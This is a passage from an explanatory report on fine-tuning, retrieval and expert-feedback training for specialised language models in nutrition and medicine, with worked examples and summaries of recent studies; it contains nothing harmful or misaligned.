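A model's parameters, also called weights, mostly sit in large matrices, which are grids of numbers that multiply the model's internal signals. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in every matrix. This takes a lot of memory, and each specialised version is as large as the original model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, leaves the original matrix W alone and trains a small addition to it:

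W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA is the same size as W, but r, known as the rank, is small, so B and A contain few numbers. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves as it did before fine-tuning.

In GPT-3, Hu and colleagues' largest example, d and k are both 12,288 for these matrices, so W has 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 parameters. With r = 4, B and A have 12,288 × 4 = 49,152 each, or 98,304 together, which is 1,536 times fewer. Training only some of the matrices this way reduced the file for each specialised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, though running it still requires the original model. If the developer adds BA to W after training, the model runs as fast as before.

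Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples. LoRA fell behind when the data contained more information than the added matrices could hold, which is a likely problem in continued pre-training. The best learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, was about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. A developer who uses the same rate for both may wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work.

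*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change a model's weight matrices in structurally different ways. So even if the LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions of a model score the same on the field's test, each needs to be tested separately for side effects.

### What happens when the examples contain new facts

A set of example answers written by specialists will contain some facts that the model has never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training on such facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They first measured what the model knew by asking it simple questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set they collected the model's top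 answer and 16 answers with some randomness added, which gave 170 answers per question, and they used these to sort the facts into four categories.

| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Top answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
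| Weakly known | Top answer never right, random answers sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

A fact that the model had stored but could not recall would count as unknown here. After fine-tuning, however, the model answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, so training on other facts did little to help it recall any facts it had stored.

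Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different mixtures of known facts (the top three categories) and unknown ones. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly. Its accuracy on new test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. As it went on to learn the unknown ones, accuracy fell. A linear regression summarises the pattern:

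Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the whole training set made up of known facts that the model has *fitted*, meaning that it now gives the answer in the example. U is the same share for unknown facts. Suppose half the set is known and half unknown, and the model has fitted all of the known half, so K = 0.5. If it has fitted a tenth of the unknown half, U is 0.05 and the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.415, or about 40.1%. If it has fitted all of the unknown half, U is 0.5 and the predicted accuracy is about 36.4%. The measured accuracy for such a set was 43.0% at the best stopping point and 38.8% after 50 passes. The formula's predictions are a few points too low, but the predicted drop is roughly the right size.

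A regression alone can't show that the unknown facts caused the damage, so the researchers removed them and trained on the remaining known examples. This made almost no difference at the best stopping point, but after 50 passes the model trained without the unknown examples did much better. When they trained a model only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known test facts was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

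Training only on maybe-known facts, which the model had previously recalled only some of the time, gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training only on highly known facts. Most of the gain came from better recall of other maybe-known facts. This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can improve recall. A developer could apply it to nutrition by asking the base model each question ten times and favouring for training those it gets right only some of the time.

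Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answer to every unknown example with "I don't know". The model then attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, while the model that always answered got 43% right and 57% wrong. For dietary advice that could harm someone, avoiding 35 wrong answers in a hundred seems worth losing seven right ones.

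The experiment used one model and very short answers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) has since reported the same pattern in two Qwen models and a Llama model, all with eight billion parameters or fewer. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies that found the pattern in long answers and ordinary instruction data. Nobody appears to have shown how strong the effect is in the largest current models.

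This makes it important to choose when to stop training. Dai and colleagues checked their model against held-out comments every 200 steps and kept the best version. Such a check should also include questions that the base model answered reliably, because a model can keep improving on the new examples while losing old facts.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that if training keeps rewarding a model for answers it has no basis for, the model may learn to give baseless answers elsewhere too. Later experiments suggest a more specific cause.

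Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They continued pre-training a small Qwen model on some of these people, the "known" ones, and held others back as "new". When all the fine-tuning examples about one attribute, such as field of study, were new, accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell somewhat on the other attributes and on real facts from Wikidata. Even a few new facts did considerable harm when the fine-tuning set contained no known facts of the same type, but they did much less when it contained some.

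The damage coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. After the model was trained on new facts, its answers depended less on the person's name and more on the surrounding words of the question. By analogy, a model trained on unfamiliar facts about the iodine in various seaweeds might answer from the words "how much iodine" and give too little weight to the seaweed's name. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored attention to the name and removed much of the damage. For a nutrition data set, this suggests mixing familiar facts of each type with the new ones and placing some of the familiar facts at the end.

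Kaplan and colleagues tested the habit explanation more directly. They taught a model the countries of invented places. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Training rewarded the same number of baseless answers with both kinds, so a habit should have done equal harm. After learning a million new facts, the model lost 39 percentage points of accuracy on real places with the realistic names, and at most four with the codes. Names that were partly code produced drops in between. In a test with 10,000 facts, the drop in accuracy grew from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the names became more realistic.

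They explain this by treating the model as a memory in which every fact has a key, a list of numbers that represents its subject. Learning a new fact changes the score of an answer to an old question by roughly

η × a × (k<sub>new</sub> · k<sub>old</sub>),

where η is the learning rate, a measures how strongly the new fact pushes towards that answer, and the last term is the overlap between the two keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents the two names similarly. A random code has little overlap with Milan, so learning it does little harm.

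This is strong evidence against habit as the main cause, at least for places and countries. Habit may still contribute, since Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning somewhat worsened answers to types of question that were absent from the training data. If overlap matters most, adding facts about nutrition could be a problem, because vitamins, fatty acids and food additives often have similar names and appear in similar sentences. Training a model on a new fact about one could make it less accurate on old facts about similar substances, though nobody has tested this directly.

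### Teaching facts through rewritten documents

One way to add knowledge from a small collection of documents to a model is to have a language model rewrite the documents many times, then continue pre-training on the rewrites. *SPA* (2026) says the aim is for the model to answer questions about the collection without access to the documents. Rewriting presents each fact in many wordings, which repeating the same page does not.

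Methods produce variety in different ways. EntiGraph picks out the main things a document mentions and writes new text about how they relate, so a guideline on kidney disease might yield a passage on how potassium relates to dialysis. In Active Reading, a model first proposes ways to study the document. According to *AFCS* (2026), these include paraphrasing, linking facts, self-testing and drawing analogies.

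In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared such methods on 265 stories of about 6,000 tokens each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million tokens of generated text, more than 400 times the stories' combined length, and mixed in 10% general web text. Accuracy levelled off when they used only rewritten documents or only question-answer pairs, but kept rising with more data when they used equal amounts of both.

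Question-answer pairs and rewritten documents seem to teach a model different things. When the model trained on rewrites of the stories, adding question-answer pairs about unrelated medical records helped it answer questions about the stories. So the pairs partly teach a model how to recall what it has stored. Pairs about the stories themselves helped more, so they also teach facts. Pairs worked poorly unless their answers included a short explanation. In the final recipe, the rewriting model was also prompted to focus on a particular question each time, which made the documents more varied. This recipe beat retrieval in five of six settings.

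Larger models needed less generated text. The researchers estimated that a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters needed 102 times as much generated text as original text to match retrieval, and one with 1.7 billion needed 813 times as much.

This method is particularly risky for specialised science because a model that broadens findings when it summarises papers may also do so when it rewrites them, and could put the broader claim into hundreds of training documents. Han and colleagues scored answers to questions, which would not reveal this problem. Anyone using the method on nutrition research should check a sample of the rewrites for missing doses, populations and statements of uncertainty before training on them.

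### Sounding like a specialist before knowing more

A developer with enough real documents can skip the rewriting. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (November 2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues continued the pre-training of eight Qwen models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. They saved each model 18 times during training and tested every version with multiple-choice medical questions. They also had GPT-5 mini compare each version's free-form answers with those of the original model.

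The models typically reached 90% of their eventual gain in comparisons of free-form answers after 1.7 billion tokens, but needed 3.5 billion to reach the same share of their gain on medical questions. Free-form answers improved first in five of the six models for which the researchers could estimate both, although with so few models the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Consistent with this, separate ratings of the answers showed that helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factual accuracy kept improving.

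A developer who stops training when the answers start to sound medical may therefore stop too soon. A preference score from another language model is a poor guide, because it depends largely on the style that the fine-tuned model learns first. No clinicians rated the answers in this study, so it doesn't show which answers they would have preferred.

The gains were also uneven. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations scored using physicians' rubrics, only two of the eight models scored higher after training than before. This is only a rough indication, because the researchers used just 180 conversations, most of them machine-translated. The newer Qwen3 models generally gained less than the Qwen2.5 models, probably because they had less left to learn from such text. The best result was for Qwen2.5 7B, whose preference score against the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family rose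 from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 would mean the two were equal. That is a real benefit for a clinic that can't run the larger model, but the larger model was still slightly ahead without any medical training.

Medical training can also make a model worse at medical language. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, September 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. One task was to choose the right definition of a term in a patient's record from five options. The general-purpose model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. The other was to judge whether a word was being used as jargon, where guessing would score 50%. The general-purpose model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, a statistically significant difference.

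Of the 368 items that only the medical model got wrong, 367 were ordinary terms that it called jargon. It was also more overconfident, meaning that answers it gave a high probability were right less often than that probability implied. Keng and Sun traced much of the problem to a small set of the model's components, which pushed towards the answer "jargon" more strongly after the medical training. Reducing the influence of these components closed the gap with the general-purpose model. The training had apparently made the model more ready to see medical terms without destroying what it knew about them.

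One pair of small models is too little evidence that medical fine-tuning usually fails, but it does show that a model labelled as medical still needs to be compared with its base model. The comparison should include confidence, because users are most likely to act on confident answers.

### Preventing and detecting forgetting

A model can lose earlier abilities during further training, which researchers call forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues compared several remedies for the forgetting of facts, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other facts it had recalled reliably before the training.

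| Training | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 95% | 78% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94% | 78% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| All parameters, with self-distillation | over 93% | 91% |
| All parameters, no new facts in the data | – | 96% |

Attention layers pass information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge. Training only the attention layers taught the model the format of the task but almost no new facts. This suits a developer who wants to change only the style of the answers. Dai and colleagues applied LoRA only to attention matrices, so their dietary-feedback model probably learned much more about how dietitians write than about nutrition.

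Self-distillation is for developers who do want new facts. They first train the model briefly on known examples and keep a frozen copy of it. As training continues, they add a second penalty to the usual one:

total penalty = penalty on the examples + λ × difference from the frozen copy

The difference is between the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token, and λ sets its weight. Penalising this difference reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 percentage points to 2. On 15,000 examples of ordinary instructions, it reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. Penalising changes in the model's parameters instead did not have this effect.

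LoRA protects against forgetting less well than its reputation suggests. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that models trained with LoRA on programming and mathematics forgot less than fully fine-tuned models, but generally also learned less. When Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA at several ranks, the model forgot nearly as many facts as it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

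To limit the loss of general skills during continued pre-training, developers commonly mix general text into the new material. Han and colleagues, for example, used 10% web text. Developers can also merge models by blending the trained model's parameters with those of the original, as Doll and colleagues did with all their models. Qwen3 4B's score on a school mathematics test fell from 71.2% to 57.9% after training on medical text, and merging brought it back to 72.2%. Such a loss would matter to a dietitian, because a model that is worse at arithmetic may also be worse at adding up a menu.

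Doll and colleagues report no catastrophic forgetting, because every merged model matched or exceeded its original on average across five general tests. But the largest model, Qwen3 8B, fell from 78.8% in mathematics before training to 76.2% after merging, even though its average rose. A drop that small could be chance, and repeating the test with more problems would show whether it was.

For a nutrition model, the tests for lost abilities should therefore report separate results for familiar facts close to the new ones, arithmetic, reasoning about unfamiliar cases, and how often confident answers are wrong. The developer should also read some of the model's ordinary answers to check whether they leave out warnings that the base model gave. If an earlier saved version passes these tests and the final one does not, the earlier one is the better choice, even if it has learned fewer of the new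 facts.

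## Comparing fine-tuning with the alternatives

To be worth the effort, a fine-tuned model has to beat both its base model and the alternatives, which usually take less work than training. The developer could improve the base model's prompt, use retrieval to give it relevant documents, or switch to a newer general-purpose model. Most published comparisons come from medicine. Small medical models have recently scored several points higher than their base models, but larger general-purpose models usually still do better, and giving models good sources can remove much of the advantage of tuning.

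### Making the comparison fair

Developers of medical models have often tested them in ways that favour them. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) reviewed how developers had evaluated nine such models. Six of the evaluations compared the model with its base model. None tested for statistical significance, and only two accounted even partly for the effect of the prompt.

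Jeong and colleagues then ran their own comparison, pairing each of ten medical language models (7 to 70 billion parameters) with its base model. The only difference within each pair was the extra medical training.

They chose the prompt separately for every model, because scores can depend on small details such as whether asterisks or hash signs mark the word "Question". For each test, they tried all 110 combinations of 11 prompt formats and 10 sets of worked examples, and kept the one that did best on separate practice questions. This choice affected the results for a model called Clinical-Camel-70B. It beat its base model on 6 of 11 tests of medical knowledge when both used the prompt that suited Clinical-Camel best, but on none when each model's prompt was chosen separately.

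To allow for chance, they used the bootstrap method. For a test with 500 questions, the computer draws 500 of them at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the two models' accuracy. It does this 10,000 times. If the middle 95% of the differences all favour one model, that model wins. Otherwise, the result is a tie.

With both precautions, and no worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.0% of the comparisons on medical knowledge. Without the precautions, the same models won 74.2% on the same questions, when the prompt suited only the medical model and any difference counted as a win.

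A fair test also needs questions that are in neither model's training data. Some of the medical models had trained on practice questions from the same exams used in the test, so Jeong and colleagues left those results out.

### Against the base model

The medical models did worst on questions about clinical notes, such as what an abbreviation means or whether a statement follows from the note. With three worked examples in the prompt, they beat their base models in 8 of 30 comparisons (26.7%), tied in 5 (16.7%) and lost in 17 (56.7%).

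Some of the medical models' losses came from the form of their answers. When the researchers forced every model to pick one of the listed options, the medical models' losses on clinical notes fell to 43.3%. Their losses on medical knowledge fell further, from 38.2% to 14.6%, but their wins stayed at about one in ten. Medical training had apparently made some models worse at answering in the required form without adding much knowledge. It probably added little because nearly all of these models had trained mainly on PubMed articles, which developers of general-purpose models often include in their own training data.

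Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions for each task. The medical versions then kept a small lead on medical knowledge, averaging 1.6 percentage points, but on clinical notes both versions did well and 90.7% of comparisons were ties. Training on the task helped, and earlier training on extra medical articles made little difference.

All of these models date from 2023 and 2024. Two studies from April 2026 report clearer gains for small models. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 with MedGemma, a medical model built on it. On 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, where guessing would score 25%, Gemma scored 46.4% and MedGemma 53.3%, a gain of 6.8 points before rounding.

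To test whether chance could explain the gain, Buskila used McNemar's test, which ignores questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Only Gemma was right on 144 questions and only MedGemma on 231, so

χ² = (|144 − 231| − 1)² / (144 + 231) = 19.7.

If the models were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur in fewer than 5% of tests, and a value of 19.7 or higher in fewer than 1 in 10,000.

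The other April study, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), is by the German group that later tracked eight Qwen models through medical training. The group continued the pre-training of three models on German medical web pages, then merged each with its original version. Average accuracy on four German medical tests rose from 49.7% to 56.5% for Mistral 7B and from 59.1% to 65.3% for Qwen2.5 7B. A 24-billion-parameter model gained only 3 points, which could be chance.

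These results may be better than the earlier ones because the German medical pages probably contained more that was new to the models than PubMed did. BioMistral, a medical model trained on mostly English text, scored lower than Mistral 7B without the extra training on three of the four German tests. However, neither April study chose prompts separately for each model, so part of the gain may come from answering better in one format.

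### Against larger and newer models

A small model that gains six points from training may still be worse than a larger model without that training. Doll and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini compare free-form answers to medical questions. Qwen2.5 7B won 9% of its comparisons with a 24-billion-parameter model that had no medical training. After Qwen was trained on medicine, it won 31%, but the larger model still won most of them. Medical training also made the larger model's free-form answers worse, and it increased the number of answers in which Mistral 7B mixed languages from 12 to 207 out of 216.

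The gap is also wide in laboratory science. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,116 chemistry, biology and materials science questions about what a particular experimental result supports. Many require reading an image, such as a spectrum or a photograph of a gel. The researchers have added newer models since the paper first appeared in August 2026. Four specialised models averaged 25.0%, and 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%. The best specialised model scored 29.0%, and the best general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%.

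These averages don't show that specialisation made the models worse. All four specialised models belong to one family, Intern-S, and Han and colleagues point out that they also differ from the others in size and training. Measuring the effect of specialisation would require testing their base models too. But a laboratory that only needs to choose a model can still use the averages, which on this test favour a leading general-purpose model.

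A specialised model can still outperform general-purpose ones if its developer starts from a leading model. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology. According to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, it beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, which tests skills such as reviewing literature and designing laboratory protocols. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, reported that in June it ranked above GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on another biology test. That ranking left out Anthropic's models. The lead on LABBench2 was also narrow, and general-purpose models have improved since.

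By November 2026, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 models could do work that biologists had usually given to specialised software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how they design proteins using reasoning and ordinary computer code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), describes a laboratory experiment in which GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Of the 322 designs the laboratory made, 35 (10.9%) attached, including at least one for every target.

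Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequence for each shape and helped choose which candidates to make, so the 10.9% is a result for the combination of models. RFdiffusion, a program built for designing proteins, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, though a fair comparison would need the same targets and laboratory methods. On a computer test of designing a protein around a required feature, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower than RFdiffusion.

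RFdiffusion is not a fine-tuned language model, so these results bear only indirectly on whether to fine-tune one. They do suggest that a developer could instead let a strong general-purpose model call specialised software for particular steps. In nutrition, that software could be the food-database calculator that Çalık and colleagues recommended for diet plans.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval leaves the model's parameters alone and changes what it reads before answering. Parameswaran, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhancement*, built such a system for questions about diet and heart disease. It works like this:

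1. The developer collects trusted documents. Theirs came to 15,074 words, from the American Heart Association's 2021 dietary guidance and its website.
2. A program cuts the documents into passages. Theirs followed the headings. Buskila instead used passages of 512 tokens that overlapped by 50.
3. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
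4. When a user asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector q. The program compares q with the vector p of every passage, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, (q · p) / (|q| |p|). A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way.
5. The program selects the closest passages, five in the heart-diet system.
6. It places them in the prompt with the question and tells the model to use them in its answer.

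Similar meaning is not always enough to find the right passage, so some systems also count shared words. Buskila ranked passages by 0.6 × similarity of meaning + 0.4 × overlap in wording and kept the top three. Suppose that, for a question about sodium, a general passage on blood pressure scores 0.80 for meaning and 0.30 for wording. Its total is 0.60. A passage that names sodium and scores 0.72 and 0.70 gets about 0.71 and ranks higher. (These scores are invented.)

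Retrieval suits fields whose advice changes. When advice changes, as US advice on full-fat dairy did, the operator of a retrieval system can replace one document, whereas a model that has learned the old advice needs more training. But retrieval can still fail if the system finds the wrong passages or the model misuses the right ones.

### When sources replace training, and when they don't

Two studies from spring 2026 tested retrieval on Gemma and MedGemma and seem to disagree. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) asked models to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The models were given either the title alone, and had to work from memory, or the title with a set of abstracts. These were either the abstracts of all the pooled studies or those that a search found among 25,000. Three language models scored each conclusion from 0 to 5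 against the published one. On a sample of 20 meta-analyses, their scores agreed fairly well with those of people with a background in pharmacy, biology or health.

Buskila repeated the exam questions with retrieval, using passages from explanations written for a different set of medical exam questions. The table compares the two studies.

| Task and sources | Gemma | MedGemma | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
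| Exam questions (4B models), no sources | 46.4% | 53.3% | 6.8 points |
| Exam questions, retrieved passages | 47.3% | 51.4% | 4.1 points |
| Conclusions (27B models), no sources | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Conclusions, 5 abstracts per search | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Conclusions, 10 abstracts per search | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |
| Conclusions, all the correct abstracts | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |

In *MedMeta*, sources helped much more than medical training. Gemma with the correct abstracts scored 2.58, well above MedGemma without them. Giving both models those abstracts shrank the gap between them from a statistically significant 0.40 to 0.14, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Ha and colleagues conclude that sources largely neutralise the benefit of medical training. That is fair for the correct abstracts, but most of the gap remained when each search returned five abstracts. Real users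 have to rely on a search, so medical training may help them more than it did in the test with the correct abstracts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger general-purpose model, scored 2.90 without any sources, slightly above MedGemma's 2.72 with all the correct sources, though the difference could be due to chance.

On the exam questions, retrieval did not significantly help either model. It changed many answers, but about as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. With retrieved passages, Gemma correctly answered 156 questions that it had previously got wrong, and got 145 wrong that it had previously got right. For MedGemma the figures were 124 and 148.

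The results most likely differ because only Ha and colleagues ensured that their sources contained the answer. They kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions a reader could infer from the abstracts, so the correct abstracts were bound to help. Buskila used general explanations that might not mention the point in question. The tasks also differ. Diagnosing a patient or choosing the next step in an exam question often takes reasoning that no passage can supply, whereas a meta-analysis's conclusion mostly summarises what the abstracts report.

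Buskila also suggests that a model with 4 billion parameters may struggle to read three passages and solve a problem at once. Size may matter, but a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters improved from 2.27 to 2.72 in *MedMeta* when it had the correct abstracts. Giving the 4-billion-parameter models passages known to contain the answer would help show whether the problem is the models or the passages they were given. If they still failed, better searching would not help them.

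Larger models gain more from searching, but they also make new mistakes. Han and colleagues let 11 models use web search, and all but one could also run code. Accuracy rose for every model, though the best one improved only from 54.9% to 56.1%. The researchers traced 708 corrected answers and 250 newly wrong ones to the tools. In nearly half of the new errors, the model had poorly combined what it found with the experimental evidence in the question.

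A retrieval system also depends on the quality of its documents. In another part of *MedMeta*, Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in every abstract. All seven models wrote conclusions that followed the false abstracts, and their scores fell to about 1 out of 5, lower than when they had only the title. The task was to summarise the evidence supplied, so the models were partly doing what they had been asked to do. But an outdated or badly summarised document would mislead someone asking about diet in the same way, and these results give no reason to expect the model to flag the error.

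### Two remedies for the same nutrition model

In nutrition, two groups tried to improve the same base model, Llama 3 70B, and tested it on the same 30 questions, so their results can be compared unusually closely. The questions cover diet and heart health, including salt, cooking oils, eggs, alcohol and ketogenic diets.

Parameswaran and colleagues tested retrieval on 30 questions. Three reviewers judged the base model's answers inappropriate for 12 of the questions, and the retrieval system's answers inappropriate for one. They also found potentially harmful answers from the base model, such as a fixed daily calorie target for everyone, but none from the retrieval system.

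In *Digital twin–supported behavioral intention in mothers of young children*, Nakamura, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning instead. They built 2,481 training examples, one for each food in Japan's national food composition tables, and trained the model with a form of LoRA on a single graphics processor. Three dietitians judged, on average, about 18 of the base model's 30 answers appropriate, and 27 of the fine-tuned model's.

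It is tempting to compare 29 acceptable answers with 27 and conclude that retrieval won. But 30 questions are too few for that. For a proportion p̂ from n questions, a standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Fine-tuning gave 27 good answers out of 30, and retrieval gave 29. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of good answers is 74% to 97% with fine-tuning and 83% to 99% with retrieval. If the four bad answers had fallen at random among the 60, they would have split at least this unevenly 61% of the time. Reliably telling a true rate of 90% from one of 97% would take a little over 200 questions.

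The two studies also counted differently. Parameswaran and colleagues asked each question three times and classed it as "partially appropriate" if at least one reviewer found at least one of the three answers inappropriate. The retrieval system had ten such questions, leaving only 19 with appropriate answers throughout. The base model had six, leaving at most 12. Retrieval looks worse than fine-tuning if the partially appropriate questions are excluded, but better if they are counted as appropriate. The reviewers mostly attributed the retrieval system's partial failures to a lack of clarity.

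Each study also has its own weaknesses. The retrieval system's prompt included a sample answer and an instruction to refer the user to a professional if the documents did not contain the answer. The base model's prompt had neither, so some of the improvement may come from the prompt. Three of the researchers served as the reviewers and judged the answers against the same association's guidelines that the system could read. In the Japanese study, the fine-tuned model ran with instructions not to give definite diagnoses, and the 30 questions had little to do with its intended users, mothers of young children.

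Nakamura and colleagues' training examples paired data from food tables with a person's body measurements, practical advice in familiar portions, and the reasoning of dietitians and obstetricians. The tables alone seem unlikely to improve advice on questions such as whether a ketogenic diet suits someone with heart disease, because they only give facts such as the salt content of soy sauce.

The model probably learned more from the advice than from the numbers. The researchers trained only the attention matrices, and in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, this kind of training taught a much smaller model almost no new facts. If the same is true of Llama, fine-tuning mainly taught it to answer as a dietitian would, perhaps using facts it had already stored. Training one version on the tables without the advice and another on the advice without the tables would test this explanation.

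Finding out whether fine-tuning or retrieval works better would require the same raters to judge four versions of the model without knowing which was which: the base model, the base model with retrieval, the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuned model with retrieval. Buskila used this design for the medical exam, but nobody appears to have used it for dietary advice.

### When fine-tuning is still worth it

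The case for fine-tuning is strongest when a small model has to run on an organisation's own computers. Doll and colleagues point out that data protection rules can prevent a hospital from sending patient records to an outside company, which rules out most leading models. Medical training also produced the largest gains in small models, at six to seven points for those with 4 to 7 billion parameters. A hospital that can run a 24-billion-parameter model should try that first.

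Privacy is a reason to run a model locally, but not by itself a reason to choose fine-tuning over retrieval. Nakamura and colleagues argue that retrieval often depends on a network and gives inconsistent answers. But Buskila kept the model and its documents on a local system, and in the heart-diet study, answers were more consistent with retrieval (a score of 0.47) than without it (0.26), so retrieval does not seem to have caused the inconsistency. The researchers in that study had set the temperature to 0.5, which makes some variation likely.

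Fine-tuning is also a good choice when the task has a fixed format and plenty of correct examples. Labelling foods and estimating nutrients, where FoodyLLM made large gains, are tasks of this kind. A few hundred examples can sometimes be enough. Some of the clinical-note tasks in Jeong and colleagues' study, such as detecting diabetes or obesity from a patient's record, had only about 450 training examples, and general-purpose models did well on them after fine-tuning.

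Fine-tuning can also be worth the effort for unusual data, if general-purpose models have been trained on little of it. German medical text may be one example, and a hospital's private abbreviations would be another. PubMed articles are a poor candidate because a general-purpose model has probably already been trained on many of them.

Even when fine-tuning succeeds, a newer base model may soon outperform the fine-tuned one. In the German tests, Qwen2.5 7B scored 59.1% before any medical training, while Mistral 7B, an older model of about the same size, scored 56.5% after medical training. A developer who keeps the test questions and training data can repeat the comparison when a new base model appears, and may find that the new model does not need the training.

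## Training a model on expert feedback

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy specialists' answers, so it also learns to omit whatever a busy specialist leaves out. With expert feedback, the model writes the answers and specialists judge them. This suits a model that has learned the right facts but omits a warning or overstates a finding. In medicine, the method has made small models' answers meet doctors' criteria much more often, but exam scores barely rose in the study with the widest set of tests. Other language models did most of the judging in these studies, so the results depend on how closely their judgments match a specialist's.

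### The feedback loop

Training on feedback repeats the same few steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question, often 8 or 16, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. Experts judge the answers, or state in advance what a good answer should contain.
3. The developer converts the judgements into a reward for each answer.
4. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a high reward become more likely.
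5. The adjusted model writes new answers, and the process starts again.

For step 4, the medical studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others to the same question. If R<sub>i</sub> is the reward of answer i, then its advantage is

A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose four answers get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.26, so the advantages are roughly −1.2, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.2. Training makes the tokens of the last two answers more likely and those of the first two less likely.

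Because training compares the model's answers with each other, feedback can't teach a fact that the model never produces. If none of the answers mentions vitamin B12, they all lose the same marks for it, and there is no better answer for training to reinforce.

### Four ways to record a judgement

An expert can correct a bad answer by rewriting it. Corrections contain the most information of any feedback but take the most work, and a model trained to copy them may not do better on other questions. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ClinAlign*, using questions for which doctors had described a good answer. GPT-5.1 wrote 9,000 answers to 3,000 of the questions, guided by the doctors' criteria and a clinician's ideal answer to each question. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on these answers raised its score on those questions from 41.3% to about 52%, but brought no lasting improvement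 on 2,000 new ones.

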